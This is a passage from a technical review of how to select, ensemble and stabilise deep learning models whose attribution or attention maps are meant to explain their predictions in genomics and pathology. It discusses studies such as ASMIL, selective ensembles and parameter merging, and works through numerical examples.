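Majdandzic and colleagues then scored 26 existing networks that predict which parts of DNA are accessible in human cells. There was no ground truth, so they compared a few maps by eye and found that networks with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly. But the most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. In the published figures, the rank correlation between k-attr-mean and accuracy is about −0.5.

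This does not prove that accurate networks have worse explanations. Majdandzic and colleagues warn that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned a broader set, so a lower score may come from a more complete model. The conflict also occurs mostly between architectures. In 12 pairs of networks with the same architecture and prediction target, the exponential version always had the higher k-attr-mean and was more accurate in nine.

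### Choosing architectures on simulated data

Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022) choose an architecture before turning to real data. Their software, *seqgra*, generates sequences from user-specified rules, such as "these two motifs, at most three letters apart". It then trains networks on the sequences and checks whether the networks' attributions fall on the letters placed according to the rules.

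In one test, the rules imitated SOX2 and POU5F1, two proteins that bind to DNA side by side. One architecture connected every letter to a hidden layer. The other scanned the DNA for patterns 11 letters long, enough to cover both proteins' motifs. The second predicted better on both simulated data and real binding data. On the real data, its attributions fell almost entirely on the two motifs, unlike those of the first. This is encouraging, but the test compared only two architectures, and the researchers had designed one of them around the known answer.

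Krismer and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data always simplify the real task. They argue that an architecture that does well in simulation may still fail on real data, but one that does badly in simulation is unlikely to improve on noisier data. Simulation is therefore most useful for ruling out architectures.

More realistic simulations can also change the ranking. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021) kept motifs where they occur in real DNA and shuffled the letters around them. An explanation method that had done well on simpler simulated DNA did poorly on this more realistic data. They compared explanation methods rather than architectures, but the choice of architecture could be just as sensitive to the simulation.

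### Adding a preference to the training loss

*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) builds a preference for plausible attributions into training. The loss is L = L_c + λL_p, where L_c measures prediction error, L_p penalises implausible attributions and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

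Motifs are several letters long, so attributions that flicker from one letter to the next are probably noise. A Fourier transform splits the attribution map into slow and fast waves. If m̂ᵢ is the share of wave i, with higher i meaning faster, the penalty is:

L_p = 1 − Σ wᵢm̂ᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 up to a cut-off T, which corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, and 1 / (1 + (i − T)^0.2) above it. A map made only of waves at or below the cut-off has no penalty, while a map made only of the wave ten steps above it has a penalty of 0.61.

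The researchers trained models with 30 initialisations, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the best accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on all four datasets, and maps from different seeds agreed more. On simulated DNA, the share of attribution that fell on true motifs rose from 22% to 66%.

The study also shows that selecting by accuracy can make explanations worse. L2 regularisation, which keeps a network's parameters small, improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did. But it lowered the overlap between attributions and known binding regions, measured by AUC-PR, from 0.595 to 0.585, while the Fourier penalty raised it to 0.616. Models trained with two other penalties, which encourage smooth and sparse attributions respectively, initially reached 0.616 and 0.619 but predicted worse. Choosing λ by validation loss improved their predictions but removed most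 of the gain in overlap, which fell to 0.601 and 0.597.

The penalty is based on the assumption that real patterns are at least as long as the cut-off, so it would discourage a model from using a shorter pattern that was real. It also made models rely less on the overall proportion of the letters G and C, even when that proportion helped to predict the label. A biologist looking for motifs would want this, but someone who wanted to know everything that predicts binding would not.

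### The explanation method affects the choice

Any such criterion depends on how the maps are made. Majdandzic and colleagues found that two other gradient-based methods would lead to similar conclusions. But Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found that five explanation methods disagreed widely on the same trained DNA models. Even the two most similar methods shared only about 13 of their 20 most important letters (an average Jaccard overlap of 0.49). For two of the five proteins, none of the methods reliably found the known binding sites.

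The paper also reports a language-model review of 3,575 studies of interpretable machine learning in genomics. Of these studies, 86% used a single explanation method, and nearly half validated their explanations by looking at them. A researcher who selects a model by its maps should at least check whether a second explanation method would lead to the same choice.

The four practical criteria for attention models are instance labels, a synthetic copy of the task, agreement across seeds and a comparison with uniform attention.

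### A few instance labels for validation

The most direct option is to have an expert label instances in a few validation bags. Training still uses only bag labels, but the researcher can choose among accurate models by their IAUC, which can detect both random and inverted attention.

A few hundred labels can be enough. Suppose an expert labels ten key and ten unimportant instances in each of 20 positive bags. If the true IAUC is 0.80, a standard approximation that ignores differences between bags gives a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to recognise a run with an IAUC below 0.65, but not to rank two good runs that differ by 0.02.

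Research on photographs supports this approach. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues studied models that learn from image labels but also have to locate the object (*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, 2024). Models selected by classification accuracy located objects poorly. In one example, localisation was best early in training and then got worse while classification kept improving, so the choice of when to stop training favoured one task over the other.

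Murtaza and colleagues also point out that labels cost money and might be more useful for training. An earlier protocol needed hand-drawn boxes on 10,000 validation images for one dataset, and models trained on such boxes located objects better than those trained on image labels alone. Murtaza and colleagues instead used existing software to generate rough boxes, which was cheaper and gave comparable results when selecting models. A pathology group could similarly try rough tumour outlines from another model, although errors shared by both models would go unnoticed.

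Attention that matches the labels on one dataset may not match them on another. In *SGPMIL* (2025), the standard attention model had a patch-level AUC of 0.91 on the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON16 but only 0.56 on the breast tissue of BRACS. Experts may also label only the obvious instances. A model that misses the subtle ones will then look better than it is.

### A synthetic copy of the task

If no one can label real instances, a researcher can build artificial bags with the same size, number of features and share of key instances as the real ones. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* includes an artificial version of its head-scan task. Each bag has 20 to 60 slices with 768 features. In positive bags, one feature is slightly higher in a block of 12 neighbouring slices. Because the rule is known, the researchers could calculate the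 best possible classifier. Even with 10,000 training scans, the attention models barely beat an ordinary average and stayed at least 0.04 below the best possible AUC.

The benchmark used the copy to study classification, but the positions of the key slices are also known, so researchers could use the same data to measure IAUC. They could train each configuration with many seeds and drop the configurations that often fail.

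This catches configurations that can't find key instances even under simple conditions, but it misses failures caused by anything absent from the copy, such as a stain that is more common on cancer slides. The results may also be a poor guide to the real task if the copy uses the standard MIL rule but the disease depends on two kinds of cell together. In Haab and colleagues' study, configurations had far more trouble with the AND rule than with the MIL rule on the digit images. Planting known instances in real negative bags would keep more of the natural background, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

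### Agreement across seeds

Measuring agreement between seeds requires repeated training but no extra labels. A researcher can use the top-k or rank-based scores described earlier and prefer configurations whose attention maps change little between seeds. This would reveal a configuration in which most runs give the key instances high attention but a minority give them low attention.

Comparing attention across random seeds can't show that a configuration is flawed if every run makes the same mistake. It can also lead to rejecting a good configuration whose runs rely on different but equally valid parts of a slide.

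Majdandzic and colleagues' idea suggests a related check within one run: whether the instances with the most attention look alike across positive bags. Random attention would probably fail this check, but inverted attention could easily pass. Comparing the highlighted instances with those in negative bags could help, since instances equally common in positive and negative bags are unlikely to determine the label.

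### Comparing with uniform attention

The last option is to check whether accuracy falls without learned attention. There are two versions, and they answer different questions.

The first retrains the model with fixed uniform weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text. If accuracy stays the same, the task doesn't require attention, so accuracy can't show whether attention is good. On the largest dataset in the head-scan benchmark, for example, an ordinary average had an AUC of 0.920 and learned attention had 0.919. But the learned weights had an AUC of 0.74 for ranking slices with bleeding above the others, compared with 0.85 for the fixed bell-shaped curve.

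Unchanged accuracy is a warning that the attention may be unreliable, but it isn't proof. In the Gaussian MIL task, an average is enough for classification, yet most runs had a high IAUC. The check may therefore lead a researcher to reject a useful model, or at least to look for instance labels before trusting it.

The second version keeps the trained model but replaces its attention weights with uniform ones. A drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on its weights, but the weights may still be wrong. For example, the inverted model from the earlier Gaussian calculation has a weighted average of about −0.50 in negative bags and 0.04 in positive ones, so a threshold halfway between them would be −0.23. With uniform weights, the averages become 0 and 1. Both are above the threshold, so the model classifies nearly every bag as positive. If half the bags are positive, its accuracy falls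 from almost 100% to about 50%.

### Choosing a configuration or a single run

A synthetic copy can help only with choosing a configuration, which means predicting how future runs will behave. It can't help with choosing one trained model from a set of runs, because the runs trained on the copy are not the ones that will analyse real patients. Instance labels can help with both choices.

Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) show why the difference matters in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*. They simulated 10,000 people with 10,000 genetic variants, ten of which affected a trait. They chose architectures by average validation performance over five seeds, then retrained each with five more. In one example, two runs of the same architecture on the same data had similar validation losses, 0.25 and 0.31, but found different numbers of the ten variants. The chosen architectures found 64–70% of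 the variants on average. This average indicates how many a new run would typically find, but does not show how many any particular run found.

A hospital that will use one fixed model can train ten runs of an imperfect configuration and keep one whose attention does well on labelled bags. If the hospital later retrains the model on new data, it has to repeat the selection, because the old run's good attention doesn't carry over. A laboratory that publishes its settings for others to use needs a configuration that is reliable across seeds.

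Without labels, someone could keep the run whose maps agree best with the other runs' maps. This removes isolated failures but relies on the majority being right. If each of five runs independently has a 10% chance of failing, three or more will fail less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this happens 32% of the time. When most runs fail, the selected map could be wrong if the failed runs' maps resemble each other.

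### Keeping a separate test

When a researcher keeps the model with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the model's quality. Suppose 20 runs all have a true IAUC of 0.80, and a researcher scores them on four labelled bags, with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best run will appear to have an IAUC of about 0.90. The researcher should set aside some labelled bags for a final test, and should also test any chosen configuration with new seeds.

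It also helps to test models with a different kind of evidence from that used to train or select them. Tseng and colleagues penalised gradients during training but evaluated their models with DeepSHAP, another explanation method, and with independent binding experiments. If they had measured only the gradients, an improvement could have shown only that training had reduced the penalty. Likewise, someone who selects attention models by agreement should test them with instance labels or by removing instances, not with another measure of agreement.

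### When accuracy and explanation quality conflict

Many apparent conflicts between accuracy and explanation quality are too small to matter. If two configurations differ in accuracy by less than the variation between seeds, a researcher can choose the one with better explanations with little or no loss of accuracy.

For larger differences in accuracy, a simple rule is to set a minimum and choose the model with the best explanations among those that reach it, as Majdandzic and colleagues did with an AUC cut-off of 0.97. The minimum should depend on the application, for example on how many missed tumours a hospital would accept.

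Another approach is to discard every model that some other model beats on both criteria. In the published figures for DNA accessibility, this leaves seven of the 26 networks. They range from one whose predictions have a correlation of 0.69 with the measurements and whose k-attr-mean is 0.26 to one with a correlation of 0.56 and a k-attr-mean of 0.61. Someone still has to choose among the seven, but can see how much accuracy they would lose for a higher k-attr-mean. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) applies the same idea during training, treating accuracy and a simpler model's ability to imitate the main one as separate objectives. In its experiments, ordinary training on several tasks at once gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

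The right balance depends on what the model is for. Krismer and colleagues prefer a simpler, less accurate model when the aim is to understand biology, because some of the extra accuracy may come from quirks of the measuring equipment. That argument is much weaker for diagnosis, where a missed tumour harms the patient even if the map is clear.

Using one model to predict and another to explain may suit a biologist who wants to find important cells and doesn't mind which model finds them. But a pathologist checking a particular diagnosis needs an attention map from the model that made it.

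## Combining runs and stabilising attention during training

Researchers can combine runs instead of keeping only one. They can also change training to produce a better attention pattern in each run. Most studies of these methods measure average performance, which can improve without making attention maps from different seeds more alike.

### Averaging the attention of 20 runs

Haab and colleagues combined runs into an ensemble by averaging each instance's attention weight across all runs. The averaged weights in a bag still sum to 1, so they form a valid attention map.

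They built single-configuration ensembles from runs of one configuration with different seeds, and mixed ensembles from runs of several top configurations, using up to 20 runs in each. For each size they made 30 ensembles, and counted an ensemble as failed if its IAUC was 0.65 or lower. They did this once for each of the top five configurations and five times for the mixed ensembles.

The workshop version gives these failure rates:

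| Task | Single run | 20 runs, one configuration | 20 runs, mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian MIL | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian AND | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian XOR | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST MIL | about 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST AND | 21.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST XOR | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CyTOF MIL | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CyTOF AND | 16.7% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| CyTOF XOR | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

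The paper lists 0.02% for single MNIST MIL runs, but this is probably a fraction that should read 2%.

Averaging worked less well in the July version, which used noisier Gaussian data and different configurations. Haab and colleagues obtained these rates:

| Task | Single run | 20 runs, one configuration | 20 runs, mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian MIL | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
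| Gaussian XOR | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST MIL | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST XOR | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CyTOF MIL | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CyTOF AND | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CyTOF XOR | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Mixed ensembles eliminated failures in eight of the nine tasks in the workshop version and seven in the July version. The AND tasks remained the hardest.

The single-configuration figures are averages over five configurations, and both versions warn that averaging hides some configurations that fail badly. In the July version's Gaussian MIL task, a failure rate of 5.3% could mean that one configuration's ensembles failed 27% of the time while the other four never failed. Someone who picked that configuration for its accuracy would have gained much less from ensembling than the table suggests.

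Small differences between the failure rates mean little. Each rate comes from 150 ensembles, 30 for each of five configurations, so 5.3% is 8 failures and the 6.0% for mixed MNIST AND ensembles is 9. The ensembles may also have shared members, because 30 separate ensembles of 20 would need 600 runs per configuration. If Haab and colleagues drew them from the 100 runs they had already trained, two ensembles would have four runs in common on average. Zero failures in 150 independent ensembles would put the failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence, but the evidence is weaker if the ensembles overlap.

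The failure rate also doesn't show how good the successful ensembles were. An IAUC of 0.66 counts as a success, so an ensemble could pass with a mediocre map.

### When averaging helps

Suppose a bag has four instances and only A is key. A good run gives them weights of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. A uniform run gives each one 0.25. A confidently wrong run gives B 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Averaging 20 such runs gives:

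| Runs in the ensemble | A (key) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 good, 5 uniform | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 good, 19 uniform | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 15 good, 5 wrong | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 11 good, 9 wrong | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 good, 15 wrong | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Uniform runs add the same amount to every instance, so they flatten the map without changing its order. Even one good run among 19 uniform ones keeps A ranked first. Wrong runs do more damage if they all favour the same instance. Here eight wrong runs are enough to move B ahead of A despite 12 good runs, because the wrong runs' weights are more concentrated.

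Averaging runs makes an error more likely if most of them share it. As a rough model, suppose an ensemble of 20 runs fails whenever more than half of them fail. The ensemble then fails about 0.06% of the time if single runs fail 20% of the time, 13% if they fail 40%, and 76% if they fail 60%. In the last case, averaging is worse than using one run.

This also explains why mixing configurations helps. Suppose four configurations each have a failure rate of 10% and a fifth has a rate of 60%. Single-configuration ensembles would fail about 15% of the time on average, nearly always because of the fifth configuration. A mixed ensemble with four runs from each would fail only about 0.01% of the time, because the runs from the fifth configuration can't form a majority on their own.

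This model doesn't fit the July results for Gaussian AND. Since 69% of single runs failed, it predicts that about 95% of ensembles would fail, but only 32% of single-configuration and 15% of mixed ensembles did. The failed runs therefore can't all have made the same error. Many probably had nearly uniform or inconsistent attention, which a minority of good runs can outweigh.

### Majority voting

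Haab and colleagues suspected that averaging failed in some tasks because the runs disagreed about which instances mattered. They suggested majority voting, which would count an instance as important only if there was a clear consensus among the runs, but they did not test it.

Voting would limit the influence of runs with extreme weights. If each run votes for the instance with the most attention, A wins by 11 votes to 9 in the fourth row of the table, whereas averaging puts B first. But voting gives a nearly uniform run a full vote, even though its top instance may be on top largely by chance. With one good run and 19 nearly uniform ones, averaging would usually keep A first, while the vote could easily go to another instance. Many of the failed runs in these experiments may have been nearly uniform, so voting may not have done better than averaging.

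Neither method can correct an error that most runs share. Requiring a consensus could also hide real evidence. If 10 of 20 runs highlight one tumour and the other 10 highlight another, an average shows both, but neither tumour would reach a threshold of 15 votes.

### Different gradients behind the same predictions

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, studied a similar problem with gradients, which many explanation methods use instead of attention. They proved that two models can give the same label to every input and still have almost entirely different gradients.

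Their theorem applies to any two-class classifier and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. For any such pair, a second classifier exists that assigns the same labels as the first everywhere and has the same gradients as g outside an arbitrarily narrow strip around the decision boundary.

The proof constructs this classifier by shifting g. Suppose an input has two features, and its label is positive if x₁ is above 0. Take g = sin(x₂), which has nothing to do with the label. The new model's score is:

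- sin(x₂) + 1.1 where x₁ is positive;
- sin(x₂) − 1.1 where x₁ is negative.

The score is above 0 in the first region and below 0 in the second, so every label is unchanged. Close to x₁ = 0, the construction shrinks the score towards 0 so that the two parts join. Everywhere else, the gradient is 0 for x₁ and cos(x₂) for x₂. A gradient map would therefore assign all the importance to x₂, although the label depends only on x₁.

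The theorem applies to labels, not scores. In the example, the model's confidence varies with x₂, and two differentiable models with identical scores everywhere would have identical gradients. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, not that training tends to produce them.

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five datasets of tabular or medical measurements, and 200 on each of two image datasets. They compared gradient maps from pairs of networks for the same input. On a dataset of German credit applicants, two networks shared on average only 1.35 of their five most important features. On brain recordings used to detect seizures, the overlap was 12%, no better than the 14% overlap between one network's maps for different recordings. The maps were much more stable on the Adult dataset, from the US census, with an overlap of 83%.

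### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble that declines to answer when its members disagree too much:

1. Train n models with different seeds.
2. Count their votes for each class.
3. Take the two classes with the most votes, and test whether the split could plausibly have come from a fair coin.
4. Return the winning class if the p-value is at most α, and abstain otherwise.

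With α = 0.05, 10 models need a vote of at least 9 to 1, and 20 models need at least 15 to 5. Five models can never give an answer, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

For any input, the rule guarantees a probability of at most α that the ensemble returns a class other than the one this training procedure predicts most often. The most common prediction may still be wrong, and if most seeds lead to the same mistake, a selective ensemble will usually repeat it.

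In the experiments, 24 individual networks were not unanimous on 57% of the German credit test cases and 4–10% of the cases in the other datasets. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting classes for the same case. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and 3–6% of the cases in the other datasets, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 17% and 1–4%.

The researchers also averaged the networks' gradient maps for the class with the most votes. Ordinary ensembling, without abstention, roughly doubled the agreement between maps on the main measures. Abstention raised agreement further when the ensemble abstained often, as on the German credit dataset. Part of that extra gain comes from leaving out the inputs on which the networks disagree.

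A standard formula estimates how fast agreement can grow with averaging. If every map is a common pattern plus independent noise, and two single maps have a correlation of r, then two averages of n maps each have a correlation of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). On German credit, r was 0.28, so averaging 15 maps would raise it to about 0.85. The correlation approaches 1 as n grows, whether or not the common pattern is correct. Black and colleagues had no labels for which features truly mattered, so their results show that agreement between seeds improved but not that the explanations did.

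### An averaged map for a single deployed model

Even a correct averaged map can explain an individual model poorly. Suppose a slide has two tumours. Run 1 gives the left one 80% of its attention and the right one 10%, while run 2 does the reverse. The average gives each tumour 45%. If a hospital uses only run 1, the averaged map is a better guide to the slide than run 1's map, but it overstates how much run 1 relied on the right tumour.

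The mismatch could be dangerous if the deployed model is one of the failures. Attention averaged over 20 runs might highlight the tumour even though the deployed model relied on a stain. The pathologist would then trust the prediction because of evidence the model did not use.

The average is reasonable for a biologist who wants to find important cells and doesn't care which model finds them. A hospital could show the deployed model's own map and use the ensemble as a warning, for example by flagging slides where the two maps differ a lot.

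Another option is to deploy the whole ensemble and average its predictions. The averaged attention map then comes from the models that made the diagnosis, but it still isn't a complete explanation, because it counts each run's attention equally. One run's prediction may depend heavily on its top patch while another's hardly changes without its own. Removing patches and measuring the change in the ensemble's prediction would account for this.

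### Merging runs into one model

Averaging the networks' parameters avoids the mismatch, because it produces a single model with its own attention map. Mammadov and colleagues used this to reduce variation between runs in pathology:

1. Start ten copies of a model from the same initial parameters, and give each a different data order.
2. Train each copy for five passes through the data.
3. Keep the three with the highest validation AUC.
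4. Merge their parameters into one model.
5. Train the merged model for another 100 passes.

This takes 150 passes in total, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary ensemble of ten fully trained models. The copies need the same starting point because separately initialised networks may use the same parameter for different purposes, and averaging their parameters could then destroy what they have learned.

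The study tested two ways of merging. "Soup" takes the plain average of each parameter. "TIES" measures how far each parameter has moved from its starting value, discards small changes, and averages only the changes in the dominant direction. If a parameter has changed by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 in the three copies, Soup changes it by +0.1 and TIES by +0.3.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test AUC, in percent, over ten initialisation seeds for four attention-based models. DSMIL weights patches by their similarity to the highest-scoring patch, and CLAM is the model of Lu and colleagues.

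| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | Soup | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Standard attention | 83.7 ± 3.9 | 87.8 ± 1.7 | 85.5 ± 3.6 |
| CAMELYON16 | DSMIL | 86.2 ± 3.6 | 87.8 ± 2.6 | 89.0 ± 1.8 |
| CAMELYON16 | CLAM | 83.8 ± 5.9 | 89.5 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 2.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | TransMIL | 90.3 ± 2.0 | 86.4 ± 1.4 | 91.7 ± 1.5 |
| BRACS | Standard attention | 78.4 ± 3.1 | 84.6 ± 1.5 | 84.7 ± 1.4 |
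| BRACS | DSMIL | 73.8 ± 4.7 | 80.0 ± 2.8 | 78.7 ± 1.8 |
| BRACS | CLAM | 79.6 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.8 | 79.1 ± 1.6 |
| BRACS | TransMIL | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 85.4 ± 1.5 | 85.0 ± 1.5 |

The standard deviation fell in every case, which is direct evidence of smaller differences between seeds. Some reductions, such as the fall from 3.9 to 3.6, are too small to be convincing with ten seeds. Lower variation also didn't always mean better performance. With Soup, TransMIL became more consistent on CAMELYON16, but its mean AUC fell by almost four points.

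Mammadov and colleagues measured predictions but not attention. Madhyastha and Jain's parameter averaging made attention more consistent in text models, so merging might do the same for slides. But the merging method keeps the copies with the best early validation AUC. If a classifier can succeed before attention has learned much, this could favour copies whose classifiers learn quickly but whose attention is poor. Computing the IAUC of the merged models on slides with outlined tumours would show whether that happens.

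### Steadying attention within a run

Ye and colleagues also tried to stop the oscillation in attention that they had found during training.

Their method, ASMIL, adds a second copy of the part of the model that computes attention. This copy, called the anchor, does not learn from the slide labels. After each training step, its parameters θ′ move slightly towards the main model's parameters θ:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

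The anchor changes slowly when m is close to 1. For example, if a parameter in the main model keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8 and m is 0.9, the anchor's copy eventually stays between about 0.48 and 0.52.

Training then adds a penalty for the difference between the main model's attention and the anchor's. The penalty lowers an item's score if the main model gives it more weight than the anchor does, and raises the score if the main model gives it less. After training, the anchor is no longer needed, so predictions take no extra time.

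The penalty compares the attention weights directly because different weights can give exactly the same weighted average. Ye and colleagues prove that this can happen if the instances' features are affinely dependent, meaning that some change to the weights cancels out. Affine dependence is unavoidable when a bag has at least two more instances than each instance has features. With one set of pathology features, it was true of 96–99.8% of the bags in three datasets.

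### Spreading attention more evenly

A second problem is that softmax often puts nearly all the weight on a few patches. ASMIL addresses this by replacing softmax in the anchor with a normalised sigmoid, aₖ = σ(sₖ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Because σ never exceeds 1, a very high score can't dominate a moderately high one.

The table compares the two for four patches, the first two of which contain tumour. It also includes softmax with a temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax.

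| Score | Softmax | Softmax, temperature 4 | Softmax, temperature 8 | Normalised sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| −3 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Raising the temperature brings the tumour patches' weights closer together, but it also gives more weight to the normal patches. The normalised sigmoid makes the high weights nearly equal and keeps the low ones small. Ye and colleagues prove that no single temperature can match this for every set of scores of this kind.

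They use σ only in the anchor because it is almost flat for very high and very low scores, so a model that used it directly would learn slowly. When they did use it directly on CAMELYON16, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.920. Replacing σ with sparsemax in the anchor gave an F1 of 0.938.

ASMIL located tumours on CAMELYON16 better than the five models that Ye and colleagues compared it with. FROC is the average share of tumours found at several fixed false-alarm rates. The last column gives the share of cancer slides on which the map highlighted every outlined tumour region.

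| Model | Dice | FROC | Slides with no missed region |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.087 | 3% |
| DSMIL | 0.259 | 0.451 | 48% |
| CLAM | 0.459 | 0.426 | 47% |
| CAMIL | 0.515 | 0.461 | 50% |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.525 | 0.471 | 50% |
| ASMIL | 0.586 | 0.494 | 55% |

ASMIL still missed a region on 45% of the cancer slides. It tended to give little attention to very small tumours, especially when the slide also contained a large one.

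Part of its lead may come from how the researchers turned maps into outlines. For most models, they rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and highlighted everything above 0.5. In the four-patch example, softmax would then highlight only the first tumour patch, while the normalised sigmoid would highlight both, even though the two maps rank the patches identically and have the same IAUC. A flatter map can therefore have a much higher Dice score without distinguishing tumour from normal tissue any better, so comparing the methods by IAUC or AUC-PR would be useful.

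The evidence on differences between seeds is mixed and concerns only predictions. Adding the anchor and the normalised sigmoid to the standard attention model reduced the standard deviation of F1 over five seeds from 0.031 to 0.009 on CAMELYON16 and from 0.051 to 0.009 on BRACS. But on CAMELYON16 the standard deviation rose from 0.007 to 0.026 for DSMIL and from 0.019 to 0.023 for TransMIL. The study reports no standard deviations for the localisation scores and did not compare attention maps from different seeds.

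Steadier attention within a run does not guarantee more similar attention between runs. Each anchor follows its own model, so attention in two runs could stabilise on different parts of a slide. If a run's attention starts to shift towards normal tissue, its anchor will gradually shift the same way and may then make the error harder to correct.

### Smoothing over neighbouring patches

A patch of tumour usually has other tumour patches around it, and a CT slice with bleeding usually lies next to another. Castro-Macías and colleagues use this to improve attention maps. Their operator, Sm, replaces a list of attention scores f with a smoother list g that minimises

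α Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)²

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and penalises differences between them. The second runs over all instances and keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The number α sets the balance between the two sums, starting at 0.5 and changing during training. Solving this exactly would take too much memory for a large slide, so the software approximates the answer in ten steps.

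With α = 0.5, the basic version of the operator has these effects on five slices in a row:

| Pattern | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated high score | 0, 0, 2.2, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Three high scores together | 0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 0 | 0.8, 1.6, 1.8, 1.6, 0.8 |

The isolated score falls by more than half, while the score in the middle of the group falls by less than a fifth. Smoothing suppresses random spikes, but it could also weaken the signal from a tumour that fills only one patch. By default, Castro-Macías and colleagues smooth the features before computing attention, rather than the scores.

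They compared the method with eight existing ones on three datasets of pathology slides and head CT scans. They report state-of-the-art localisation, and classification as good as or better than that of the other methods. These gains are in average performance and do not establish that maps from different seeds became more alike.

Smoothing should help if the runs highlight different patches of the same tumour, because their smoothed maps would overlap more. It can't repair uniform attention, which stays uniform, or inverted attention. Reversing the sign of every score before smoothing reverses the sign of every score afterwards, so a run that favours normal tissue would still favour it.

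Harvey and colleagues' *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* showed, through the success of a fixed bell-shaped curve, that a slice's position in a CT scan can be informative by itself. Because the curve is the same for every seed, guiding attention towards it would probably make runs agree more, but some of that agreement would come from the curve and not from anything the models had learned about the patient. Researchers would need slice labels to check that the guided attention located disease better than the curve alone, and many seeds to check that it did so reliably.
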